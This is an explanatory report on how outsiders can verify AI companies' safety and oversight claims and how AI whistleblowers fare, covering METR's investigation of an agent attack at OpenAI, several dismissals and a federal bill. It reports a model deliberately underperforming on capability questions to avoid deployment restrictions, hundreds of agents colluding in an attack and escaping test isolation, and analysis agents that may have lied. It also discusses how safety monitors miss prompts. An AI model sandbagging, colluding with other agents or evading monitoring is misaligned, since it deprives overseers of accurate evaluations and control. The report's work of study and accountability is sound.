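Volkswagen marketed its diesel cars in the United States as clean, and they passed the official laboratory test. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to test two Volkswagens and a BMW on ordinary roads, for a non-profit that had expected the cars to do well. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, while the BMW mostly stayed within the limit.

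The researchers didn't need Volkswagen's consent, because anyone could get hold of the cars and the emissions limit was published. But the road tests didn't show why the emissions were so high. For more than a year Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and it recalled cars for a software update that didn't solve the problem. In September 2015, when regulators were threatening to withhold approval of its 2016 models, it admitted that its software recognised the official test and ran the emissions controls fully only during it.

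Researchers can run similar tests on an AI model that the public can use. If Lowmoor says its chatbot refuses requests for help with weapons, a researcher can check whether it does. It is harder to tell whether a promised filter is running, because even a working filter misses some prompts. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, one of its monitors caught 77.8% of the problem prompts in a deliberately difficult set. If Lowmoor's filter did equally well, about 22% of such prompts would get through even with the filter on.

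Repeating the test helps. If each miss were independent, the chance of that filter missing five prompts in a row would be about 1 in 1,900. But five versions of the same question aren't independent, because they may all get through for the same reason. OpenAI's monitoring can also act in ways the researcher may not see, such as sending risky requests to a less capable model or flagging an account for later investigation, so getting an answer doesn't prove that the monitoring failed. A researcher who tests a filter without permission may also look like an attacker, and OpenAI can suspend accounts it suspects of malicious activity.

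Some AI models behave differently when they are being tested, much as Volkswagen's cars did. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined GPT-5.3-Codex before its release and found that it sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about its capabilities. In some cases the model's reasoning referred to avoiding restrictions on its deployment. People at Volkswagen designed the software to recognise the test, but a model can pick up such behaviour in training without anyone intending it. A difference between test results and ordinary use is therefore much weaker evidence of deceit by an AI company than it was against Volkswagen.

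Human oversight is even harder to measure from outside. A customer of Lowmoor can sometimes use timing to disprove the company's claim that a person reviews every high-risk action, but she can't use it to confirm the claim. Suppose she records when the agent proposes each such action and when the action runs. If the agent proposes deleting a database and deletes it half a second later, nobody can have read the proposal first, so the claim is false. If the deletion comes after 20 seconds, a reviewer may have studied the proposal or approved it without looking, or the software may simply have waited.

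Customers cannot test a model that only the company's staff use. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about keeping models under control.

### Being let in

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, examine its records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of their access in unusual detail.

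The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, up from the two days originally agreed. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI provided more data several times at their request.

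They also couldn't run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that even its own researchers couldn't use it. This was a sensible precaution after an attack, but it meant nobody could test how the model would have behaved in slightly different circumstances.

The researchers first agreed to two days of visits, during which they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much broader one. To check the broader set, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Without the extra visits, they would have published a less accurate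 account based on OpenAI's selection.

Three people still could not read all the transcripts in six days, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments. The researchers gave much of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR reported that these agents made errors that people took some time to notice, and it could not rule out that the agents had lied.

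The researchers established that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They didn't judge whether OpenAI had overseen its tests properly, because they had agreed with the company to answer only seven questions. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack were also out of scope. Six of the questions resembled ones METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the design of the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

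Those limits matter to anyone who suspects that a safety claim is false. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests ran under strict control and constant oversight, then ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The METR and Redwood findings help show what the agents did, but the researchers had agreed not to assess the oversight.

OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the researchers' 91-page report, according to Fortune (2026). METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand and didn't check its claims, so their same-day release doesn't mean that METR endorsed OpenAI's version.

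METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report addressed a company's public claims more directly. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models acting against human intentions was low. METR had the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. Its best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

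The withheld examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for removing them, so this doesn't prove that it misled anyone. But people who read only the public report would have thought better of the monitoring than METR did, and they still can't check the examples.

Reviews can also correct a company's statement. In early 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would sabotage the company's work. According to METR (2026), Anthropic sent a revised version about three weeks after the first, and METR expected the public text to change to match. METR wrote a second review and published both reviews, with an appendix on the differences between them. It did the same for its review that May of Anthropic's claims about automated research. Readers can therefore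 see that the company changed its text during an outside review, which would be hard to tell from the final version alone.

### Working on the company's terms

An evaluator can examine a company's records only if the company agrees. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents used inside the companies. METR could not compel companies to take part, and a company with something to hide has the most reason to refuse.

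The company usually has a say in what the evaluator publishes too. OpenAI says it supports outside assessors in publishing their work after a "confidentiality and accuracy review". For the Hugging Face investigation, it agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it kept the right to remove any other non-public information. The researchers' private report contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so the researchers had to paraphrase some of the others.

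METR partly remedies this by stating at the front of a report whether the company removed anything important. In this case, METR said that OpenAI had made no redactions that mattered to the conclusions beyond those noted in the report. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but this is better than not knowing whether important evidence is missing.

An evaluator can be under pressure even when the company applies none. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of the company's models for the analysis. It acknowledged that a harsh report "might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after the next incident. METR says this concern affected its judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions, but that it stands by its conclusions. Readers should therefore allow for the possibility that an evaluator has softened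 its tone, even if every fact in the report is right.

Companies can also change the terms of outside tests. After incidents in such tests of its models, OpenAI said it would review how it agrees their scope and when it allows internet access or weaker safeguards. A badly isolated test can harm other people, so there is good reason for the review, but the company will be deciding how freely others may examine it. Evaluators also rely on company staff willing to answer their questions, and in October 2026 OpenAI dismissed its contact person for METR.

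In September 2026, AI developers promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", among other things. Taken literally, that would be a large change, because an employee can come back the next day, follow up something odd in a log, and ask a colleague about it without first agreeing a list of questions. But an employee may still face internal restrictions like those that keep Lowmoor's engineer away from the reviewers' log, so an evaluator with the access of one ordinary employee might not be able to settle the Lowmoor case either.

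METR has asked for more than this in serious cases. It wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, and independent researchers to lead or review the investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. At OpenAI that summer, before the September promises, METR could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the main model involved, and the agreed questions didn't cover how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training.

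The access described since then has been uneven. In October, METR had a high level of access when it assessed Anthropic's research, but only the company's internal report when it reviewed the misalignment claims. Some of this work may have begun before the promises were made, so it would be unfair to call the promises broken after two months. But even where METR had good access, the public still had to rely on trust because of Anthropic's redactions.

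### Which parts of an allegation each method can prove

An allegation of misrepresentation needs all three of the parts that head the columns below.

| Method | The statement | The practice | A material and known gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing documents | Yes, if the outsider has the version in force at the time | Only as far as the company describes it | Can support an argument that the gap was material; shows knowledge only if the company published it |
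| Measuring behaviour | No, the outsider needs the company's documents as well | Yes for a public product; can sometimes rule out human review but not confirm it | A large gap helps to show that it was material, but not that anyone knew |
| Being let in | Yes, including passages withheld from the public | Yes, within the agreed scope and the records provided | Possibly, if the evaluator can see who received which warnings and may publish it |

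Combining the methods works better than relying on one. Lowmoor's customer could quote the promise that a person reviews every high-risk action, then produce her record of the agent deleting a database in half a second. That would establish the statement and one exception to it, but not whether the executive who approved the promise had ever heard of such a case.

If she sends Lowmoor her records, the company will find it harder to repeat the promise innocently. But her letter doesn't prove what Lowmoor knew before receiving it. Proving that would require the company's internal messages or a witness who was there.

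## What has happened to people who reported?

An insider who supplies that evidence may lose her job. Researchers can't easily measure how often this happens, because most reports never become public and studies mostly cover the ones that do.

### The general record

Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a US non-profit. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and come from 15 industries. For each one, they spent between 90 minutes and three hours reading interviews and press coverage, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the reports. Where the sources left a fact unclear, they gave a range, counting the unclear cases as "no" for the lower figure and "yes" for the higher.

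Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers suffered retaliation. Employers unjustly dismissed 20% to 30% of the whole sample and harassed 27% to 37%, and at least four people received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43% to 57%, made little difference to 23% to 40%, and helped 17% to 30%.

Half of the listed whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, but at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. Part of that shift comes from how the lists are made, since someone whose manager quietly fixes the problem doesn't become a famous whistleblower. But *Whistleblowing as a Protracted Process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2019) found a similar pattern in 868 cases from a British advice line. People generally tried two or more recipients inside the organisation before going outside, if they went outside at all, and looked for someone more independent each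 time.

Beri and Baker's sample contains only well-known people whose reports eventually had some effect. This could bias the retaliation figure in either direction. The figure may be too high because dismissals attract more news coverage than quiet corrections, or too low because the sample leaves out people who lost their jobs and never got anyone to listen. The sample is also small, so even if it were representative of all whistleblowers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

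Surveys include whistleblowers who never became well known. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, surveyed more than 40,000 federal employees. About a third of those who had reported wrongdoing and thought they had been identified said they had experienced reprisals or threats. The respondents judged for themselves what counted as a reprisal, and civil servants are harder to dismiss than engineers at a private company. A third may still be a better guide than two-thirds to what happens to people who never appear in a newspaper.

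Some of the harm also doesn't show up in employment records. Beri and Baker cite a study of 26 people who reported pharmaceutical companies, in which half described stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Beri and Baker also expect the social consequences to be serious in AI, where many researchers know one another and may want to work for a competitor next.

### OpenAI in 2024

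In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on methods for controlling future, more capable models. The company accused him of leaking information. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026).

Aschenbrenner gave a longer account on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that June. He said that in 2023 he had written a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop a foreign government from stealing its most valuable secrets. After a security incident, he sent the memo to members of the board, and the company gave him a formal warning. He said that when the company dismissed him, it told him the memo was a major reason it was doing so instead of giving him another warning. OpenAI told The New York Times that it appreciated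 the concerns he had raised, but that "this did not lead to his separation".

According to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI also objected to Aschenbrenner talking about policy. He had told a think tank and a friend that advanced AI would probably become a government project. He says such conversations were normal at the company. *OpenAI #8* says that if his account is accurate, the list of complaints was a failed "fishing expedition". OpenAI never published its evidence, so outsiders must rely mostly on his version.

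The law probably didn't protect the memo, because OpenAI had no legal duty to secure its models to any particular standard. An employee in the same position today would have a better case. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover the security of unreleased model weights, so he could report a failure to follow the framework as a violation of state law.

Two months after the dismissal, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies to let researchers raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024).

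The full text, which appears in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, makes four requests. Companies should drop agreements that forbid criticism, such as OpenAI's exit agreements. They should support a culture of open criticism and create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also shouldn't punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. No American law on AI has since gone as far as this last request. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws weren't enough because those laws focus on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried the signatories weren't yet regulated.

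Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the signatories accused the company of recklessness while giving few details. The objection was fair, although they gave few details partly because of the confidentiality agreements they were protesting. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, did give The New York Times a detail that others could check, the test of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval.

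More specific complaints followed in July, when The Washington Post reported employees' warnings that OpenAI had rushed the safety tests of its latest model. Five senators then asked the company how it was meeting its public safety commitments and how it measured its progress, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following whistleblower disclosure senators demand answers from OpenAI*. The senators came close to the issue of misrepresentation by asking OpenAI to compare its promises with its conduct. The employees spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them suffered for speaking.

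### Two earlier disputes in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, who led its product policy team. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow erotic conversations. She doubted that the company could keep teenagers out of it, or that its safeguards against child sexual exploitation material worked well enough. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, and that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false".

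Her doubts about the safeguards would have supported an allegation of misrepresentation only if OpenAI had told the public that those safeguards worked. A court deciding why she lost her job would need to examine the colleague's complaint and how OpenAI had handled similar complaints.

The second dispute concerned oversight directly. On 29 September, *The New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face attack, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that only quick testing would keep the models' release on schedule, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin describes a letter from members of Congress that cites the *Times* report.

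If that account is right, the executives gave the two employees a reason for accepting the problem and didn't tell them they were mistaken. This could matter in California's lawsuit, because any assurance of constant oversight that OpenAI gave after the warnings would be harder to defend as an honest mistake. But whether a company monitors its models "properly" is a matter of degree, and the warnings are not public. OpenAI didn't mention them when it answered an earlier congressional letter on 31 August.

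### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

The next case began on 1 September, when The Information published leaked details of Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI tried to find the source. Free Press Journal, summarising an investigation by The Wall Street Journal, reported that later that month OpenAI's security team called three safety researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

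Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni also worked on that investigation and was seeking an agreement among AI companies to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026), the three had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

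OpenAI suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. It reportedly found that Signal chats with him used disappearing messages. OpenAI had reason to be nervous about leaks, because one of its engineers had been arrested a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. Nobody has suggested that the three researchers were involved in that.

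OpenAI dismissed all three on 1 October. A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and each posted an account on social media.

Korbak says that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. He says the only reason OpenAI gave was how he had communicated with METR, and that it offered no examples and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

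Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, and he denies ever sharing any, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The joint letter says that board members and senior executives knew about his work with other companies, he checked in with his managers throughout, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

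Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the executive had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department failed to do so. Her email program combined the two inboxes, and when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

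All three deny being the source for The Information and point out that the article damaged the agreement they were working towards. They also mention a rumour about a shared memo from the board, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

On the day it dismissed the three researchers, OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they published their letter, it said "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company called their conduct a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

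OpenAI told NPR that each of the three researchers had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which a research leader told staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." According to the memo, OpenAI strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations to keep its promises to outside evaluators, keep its models monitorable, and let its safety staff talk openly to outsiders.

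### What the public record can settle

The two sides agree on what jobs the three researchers held and that OpenAI investigated them before dismissing them. Wang also accepts that she opened a message she wasn't meant to read. But OpenAI hasn't published the policies it says the three broke, or identified the information it says they mishandled. Employers often have good reasons to withhold such details, including the privacy of the people they dismissed, but outsiders can't judge an accusation without those details.

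Ordinary records could resolve much of the dispute. The IT department's request log would show whether Wang asked it to remove her access, and the mail system may show how many of the executive's messages she opened. Balesni's messages to his managers would show what they knew. For Korbak, the most useful document would be that summer's rules on talking to METR. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while Korbak and colleagues say the company was developing policies for the investigation as it went along. Both could be true if OpenAI had a clear general rule on confidentiality but no settled rule for this investigation.

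The Signal chats may be unrecoverable. Using disappearing messages doesn't prove a leak, since many people use them for everything. But OpenAI might reasonably object to employees discussing its work in messages that nobody could later check, especially while it was investigating a serious incident. Because the messages were deleted, OpenAI can't show what the researchers sent, and the researchers can't show that it was harmless. Greenblatt could say what he received, but a court might not consider him neutral.

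The phone checks could also worry employees who have done nothing wrong. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally bars employers from demanding access to personal messages, except those they reasonably believe are relevant to a misconduct investigation. An investigation into a suspected leak could easily qualify. An employee's phone may also hold messages to a lawyer or regulator, so a search for a leaker could reveal a whistleblower the company wasn't looking for.

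Koch and two co-authors saw a contradiction in the timing. On 12 September Sam Altman called employee-like access for evaluators "a great idea", and on 29 September OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which calls for outside evaluation. Two days later the company dismissed its contact for one of those evaluators. The dates are suggestive, but a company can want evaluators to have more information and still object to how one employee supplied it. The case would be stronger if OpenAI had then reduced METR's access, as the three feared it would. That October METR still published a critical estimate of how much OpenAI's monitoring covered, though it may have done most of the work earlier.

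On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Altman about what they called the firing of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted a promise that it wouldn't in future. Constantin reports that the letter contained eleven sets of questions and gave a deadline of 13 November. By early December OpenAI didn't appear to have published any answers, and none of the three appeared to have sued.

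### Were the three whistleblowers?

As far as the public record shows, none of the three accused OpenAI of misrepresenting its safety compliance. In their letter, they warn that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor and urge the company to keep its promises to evaluators, but they don't say that OpenAI had broken those promises. They also don't mention a report to any authority. The letter came after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them.

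They might still have made a protected disclosure earlier. As safety researchers, all three were probably covered employees under SB 53. If one of them told a manager that falling monitorability created a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, section 1107.1 could protect that conversation. Section 1102.5 could protect a report that OpenAI was breaking its own framework. Balesni discussed monitorability with senior people, but a conversation about a proposed industry agreement is not necessarily a report of danger. OpenAI reportedly objected to conversations with METR and other outside organisations, which neither statute lists as recipients of protected disclosures.

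The public thinks of the three as whistleblowers, and their dismissal could frighten colleagues just as much as if they were. But to use the whistleblower statutes, they would have to identify a particular report, made to a particular person before 1 October, that contributed to OpenAI's decision.

### Peiter Zatko and Twitter

The closest precedent for an insider telling regulators about false compliance claims comes from social media. Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker nicknamed "Mudge", became Twitter's head of security in late 2020, after teenagers had taken over the accounts of several famous people. Twitter was already under an FTC order. To settle charges that it had misled users about its security, it had agreed in 2011 not to mislead them again and to maintain a proper security programme with regular outside assessments.

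Zatko had access that few engineers have, because he reported to the chief executive, ran the teams that measured the company's security, and saw what management told the board. In his complaint, which The Washington Post published in August 2022, he alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order. He said that about half of its staff could reach sensitive live systems and that about half of its 500,000 servers ran outdated software.

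His allegations about the board resemble selective reporting in AI, because each figure presented could be accurate and the overall picture still false. He said that in December 2021 executives prepared a presentation showing that 92% of employees' computers had security software installed, but leaving out that the same software had found about a third of the computers to be insecure. The presentation also showed that fewer people had the highest level of access. That group numbered in the hundreds, while the group with broad access numbered in the thousands and had grown slightly.

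Zatko objected, and the following month he told the chief executive, Parag Agrawal, that the board's risk committee had received misleading material. Twitter dismissed him on 19 January 2022, citing ineffective leadership and poor performance. It later called his complaint inaccurate and opportunistic, since it became public while Twitter was suing Elon Musk to make him complete his purchase of the company. Twitter also pointed to the outside audits it had filed with the FTC and said Zatko had played no part in them. This was a serious reply, because a head of security may not know everything the compliance staff told the auditors.

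In June 2022 Twitter agreed to pay Zatko about $7 million, mostly for lost pay. The settlement had a confidentiality clause that exempted government whistleblower complaints and testimony to Congress. Within weeks his lawyers sent the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department a complaint of more than 80 pages, with internal documents attached. Some evidence may already have been destroyed. Musk's lawyer told a court that, under the settlement, Zatko had burned ten notebooks and deleted about a hundred computer files.

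Zatko testified to the Senate that September, and Musk added the allegations to his case against Twitter. Musk then bought the company at the original price, so no court decided whether Zatko was right. The FTC investigated Twitter's security but soon turned to how Musk was running the company. No regulator has publicly announced a penalty based on Zatko's complaint. His career recovered, and he later took senior technical jobs in the US government.

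Few people could follow his example. He was already famous in his field, had seen both the statements and the practice, and could say exactly which figures were misleading and who had received them. Even so, the public never got a ruling. The Dodd-Frank Act's protection against retaliation wouldn't have covered his dismissal, because he complained to the SEC only afterwards. Sarbanes-Oxley might have, since Twitter was then a listed company and he had first reported the misleading material to its chief executive.

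### When the evidence becomes the reason for dismissal

OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner and the three researchers dismissed in October 2026 of mishandling information. Employers made the same accusation in older cases, such as those of the auditor Charles Erhart and the defence worker Mary Cafasso, who were both sued over files they had copied. Employers also make other complaints. Twitter cited Zatko's performance, and OpenAI accused Beiermeister of discrimination. But they allege mishandled information often enough to affect how someone prepares a report.

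Employers may be using confidentiality breaches as a pretext for dismissal. AI companies treat a lot of information as confidential, and safety staff talk to outsiders constantly, so an employer that wants to remove one of them can probably find some breach. Safety staff may also break the rules more often because they talk to outsiders so much, whether or not they have upset their employer. Both explanations would lead to the same dismissals, so a handful of cases at one company can't show which is right.

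The better test is how the company treated people who did the same things without criticising it. If a sales executive at Lowmoor sends a customer confidential details of a new model over disappearing messages and gets a reminder about the policy, while a safety researcher sends them to an evaluator in the same way and loses her job, Lowmoor will struggle to explain the difference. If both lose their jobs, her case is much weaker. Lowmoor's disciplinary files would show how it treated others, but she would usually have to sue to see them.

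In court, a real breach of confidentiality helps the employer prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. The log extract that makes her report convincing to the Attorney General may therefore also be Lowmoor's best defence. A report in her own words gives Lowmoor less to use against her and still establishes the date she spoke up.

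## Which proposed changes would help, and what would they leave unsolved?

Lowmoor's engineer may lose her job for reporting that nobody reviews some of the agent's actions, and Lowmoor holds the records that would prove her right. Most proposed reforms deal with only one of these problems. A bill in Congress would make reporting safer, and a reward scheme would pay some people for taking the risk. Audits and record-keeping rules would create evidence before anyone complains.

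### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S.1792, in May 2025. The House has a companion bill, H.R.3460. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report any of the following:

- a violation of federal law connected with the development or use of AI;
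- a "failure to appropriately respond" when AI may pose a "substantial and specific danger" to national security or to the public's health or safety;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a whistleblower could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin says whistleblowers would have to act in good faith. But the bill's text requires a reasonable belief, so an honest hunch might not be enough.

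Under the bill, an employee who won would get her job back, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration. She would complain first to the Labor Department, and could go to a federal court if it hadn't decided within 180 days. The bill allows years to go to court, but an employee who noticed only that limit could lose her claim, because the Labor Department procedure comes from an airline whistleblower law that gives employees only 90 days to complain.

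Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, describe a case the federal bill would help with. A company's tests show that its new model can carry out cyberattacks causing tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds flimsy safeguards, releases the model and misrepresents the results. California has since banned some of these lies, but damage on that scale falls far short of SB 53's threshold for a catastrophic risk, while the federal bill sets no minimum.

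The bill would mostly improve on the protection a Californian employee already has when she reports a false safety statement. It would keep her case out of arbitration and double her back pay. It would matter more to freelancers and to people in states that protect few private-sector whistleblowers.

BillTrack50, a legislative tracker, lists no action on the Senate bill since it was referred to a committee on the day it was introduced. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Neither the bill nor the amendment appears to have become law by early December. Bills that haven't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors may have to start again.

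### What the bill's critics would change

AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment (CARMA), a think tank, support the bill but want to amend it. They object mainly to the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026) that no other federal whistleblower law contains this phrase. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that an employer could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

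This overstates what she must prove, because the bill also protects reports of conduct that she reasonably believes to be such a failure. But the phrase can weaken protection for someone who reports early. Suppose a tester at Lowmoor finds on Monday morning that the model gives useful help with a pathogen, and tells her manager an hour later. Lowmoor has barely had time to respond, so it hasn't yet failed to do so. If the manager dismisses her on Tuesday, Lowmoor can argue that she reported a danger but not a failure to respond to it.

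Employers would lose little if the extra words were deleted. Those words could stop the law from protecting an employee who sends an agency details of a danger that her company is already fixing, but a confidential report to a regulator does little harm in that situation. The phrase "substantial and specific danger" also comes from the law on federal employees, where courts have had three decades to work out what it excludes.

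The second criticism is that the bill covers only violations of federal law. If Lowmoor breaks its safety framework, it breaks a California statute, and an employee who reports this may have no federal protection. The omission matters less for false statements, since a lie that deceives customers or investors may also break federal law, but the employee would have to know enough law to recognize this. In California she can rely on section 1102.5 instead. A colleague in Texas, which has no general whistleblower statute for private employers, might have no protection. Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to state laws on AI and add state regulators and attorneys general to the recipients of protected reports.

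Outside evaluators are harder to protect. The bill defines an employer as someone who pays the whistleblower for work, so an evaluator at METR would have no claim against a developer that cut off her access. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting any person or organisation with access to a non-public AI system or safety information under a written agreement. Sayidali and colleagues also worry about unpaid academics and invited red-teamers, whose accounts a company can suspend.

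The bill's remedies don't suit evaluators, though, because reinstatement and double back pay don't help someone who has lost access rather than a job. A court could order the company to restore an evaluator's access, but perhaps only until the end of the current project. After that, the company could decline to invite her again, and the risk of a lawsuit might make it more cautious about inviting anyone. Protection for evaluators would work best alongside a law that required companies to give them access.

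Several smaller amendments concern pressures that are unusually strong in AI. Gitau and colleagues want to ban agreements that discourage reporting, as SEC Rule 21F-17 does, so that the law helps employees before they report. They would treat withdrawing a visa sponsorship as retaliation, and would presume retaliation if an employer acted against an employee within 90 days of a report. They would also let the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $50 million, compared with $10,000 under section 1102.5.

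*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) also recommends that the bill mention equity. It cites self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. If a court counted only cash as back pay, doubling it would give a dismissed engineer roughly $480,000 to $620,000 for each year out of work, about what she would have earned anyway. If the court counted equity too, she would get $1.1 million. Courts haven't settled whether back pay includes equity, but the bill could settle it in one sentence.

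In the same month, AIWI and CARMA gave conflicting advice on public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues would protect a whistleblower who goes public after other channels have failed, or when the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, who also worked on the Gitau analysis, advise against such a rule because it has no American precedent. Their position is probably more realistic in Congress, but it leaves employees with nowhere else to safely take a report that an agency ignores.

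### The case for narrower drafting

Bullock and Arnold support the bill, but warn that a law protecting too many disclosures could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors. They think this bill avoids the problem because it protects only reports made to officials or within the company, and probably excludes highly speculative fears. They also expect it to cost companies very little, since it only requires them not to retaliate.

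That leaves out the cost of defending claims. Suppose Lowmoor plans to dismiss a poor performer in June, and in May he reports a vague danger. The 90-day presumption that Gitau and colleagues propose would require Lowmoor to show that it had other reasons for dismissing him. It could do that easily if it had been warning him in writing since January, but if its managers seldom write anything down, it might keep him on to avoid a lawsuit. This would affect small companies more than it would affect OpenAI.

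Employers could also fairly complain that the bill covers too much of the economy, including disputes unrelated to the dangers that prompted it. It isn't limited to frontier developers, and it protects reports of any federal violation "related to or committed during" the use of AI. If a warehouse underpays its staff and uses an AI tool to schedule their shifts, an employee fired for reporting the wage violation might argue that the bill covers his report and entitles him to double back pay.

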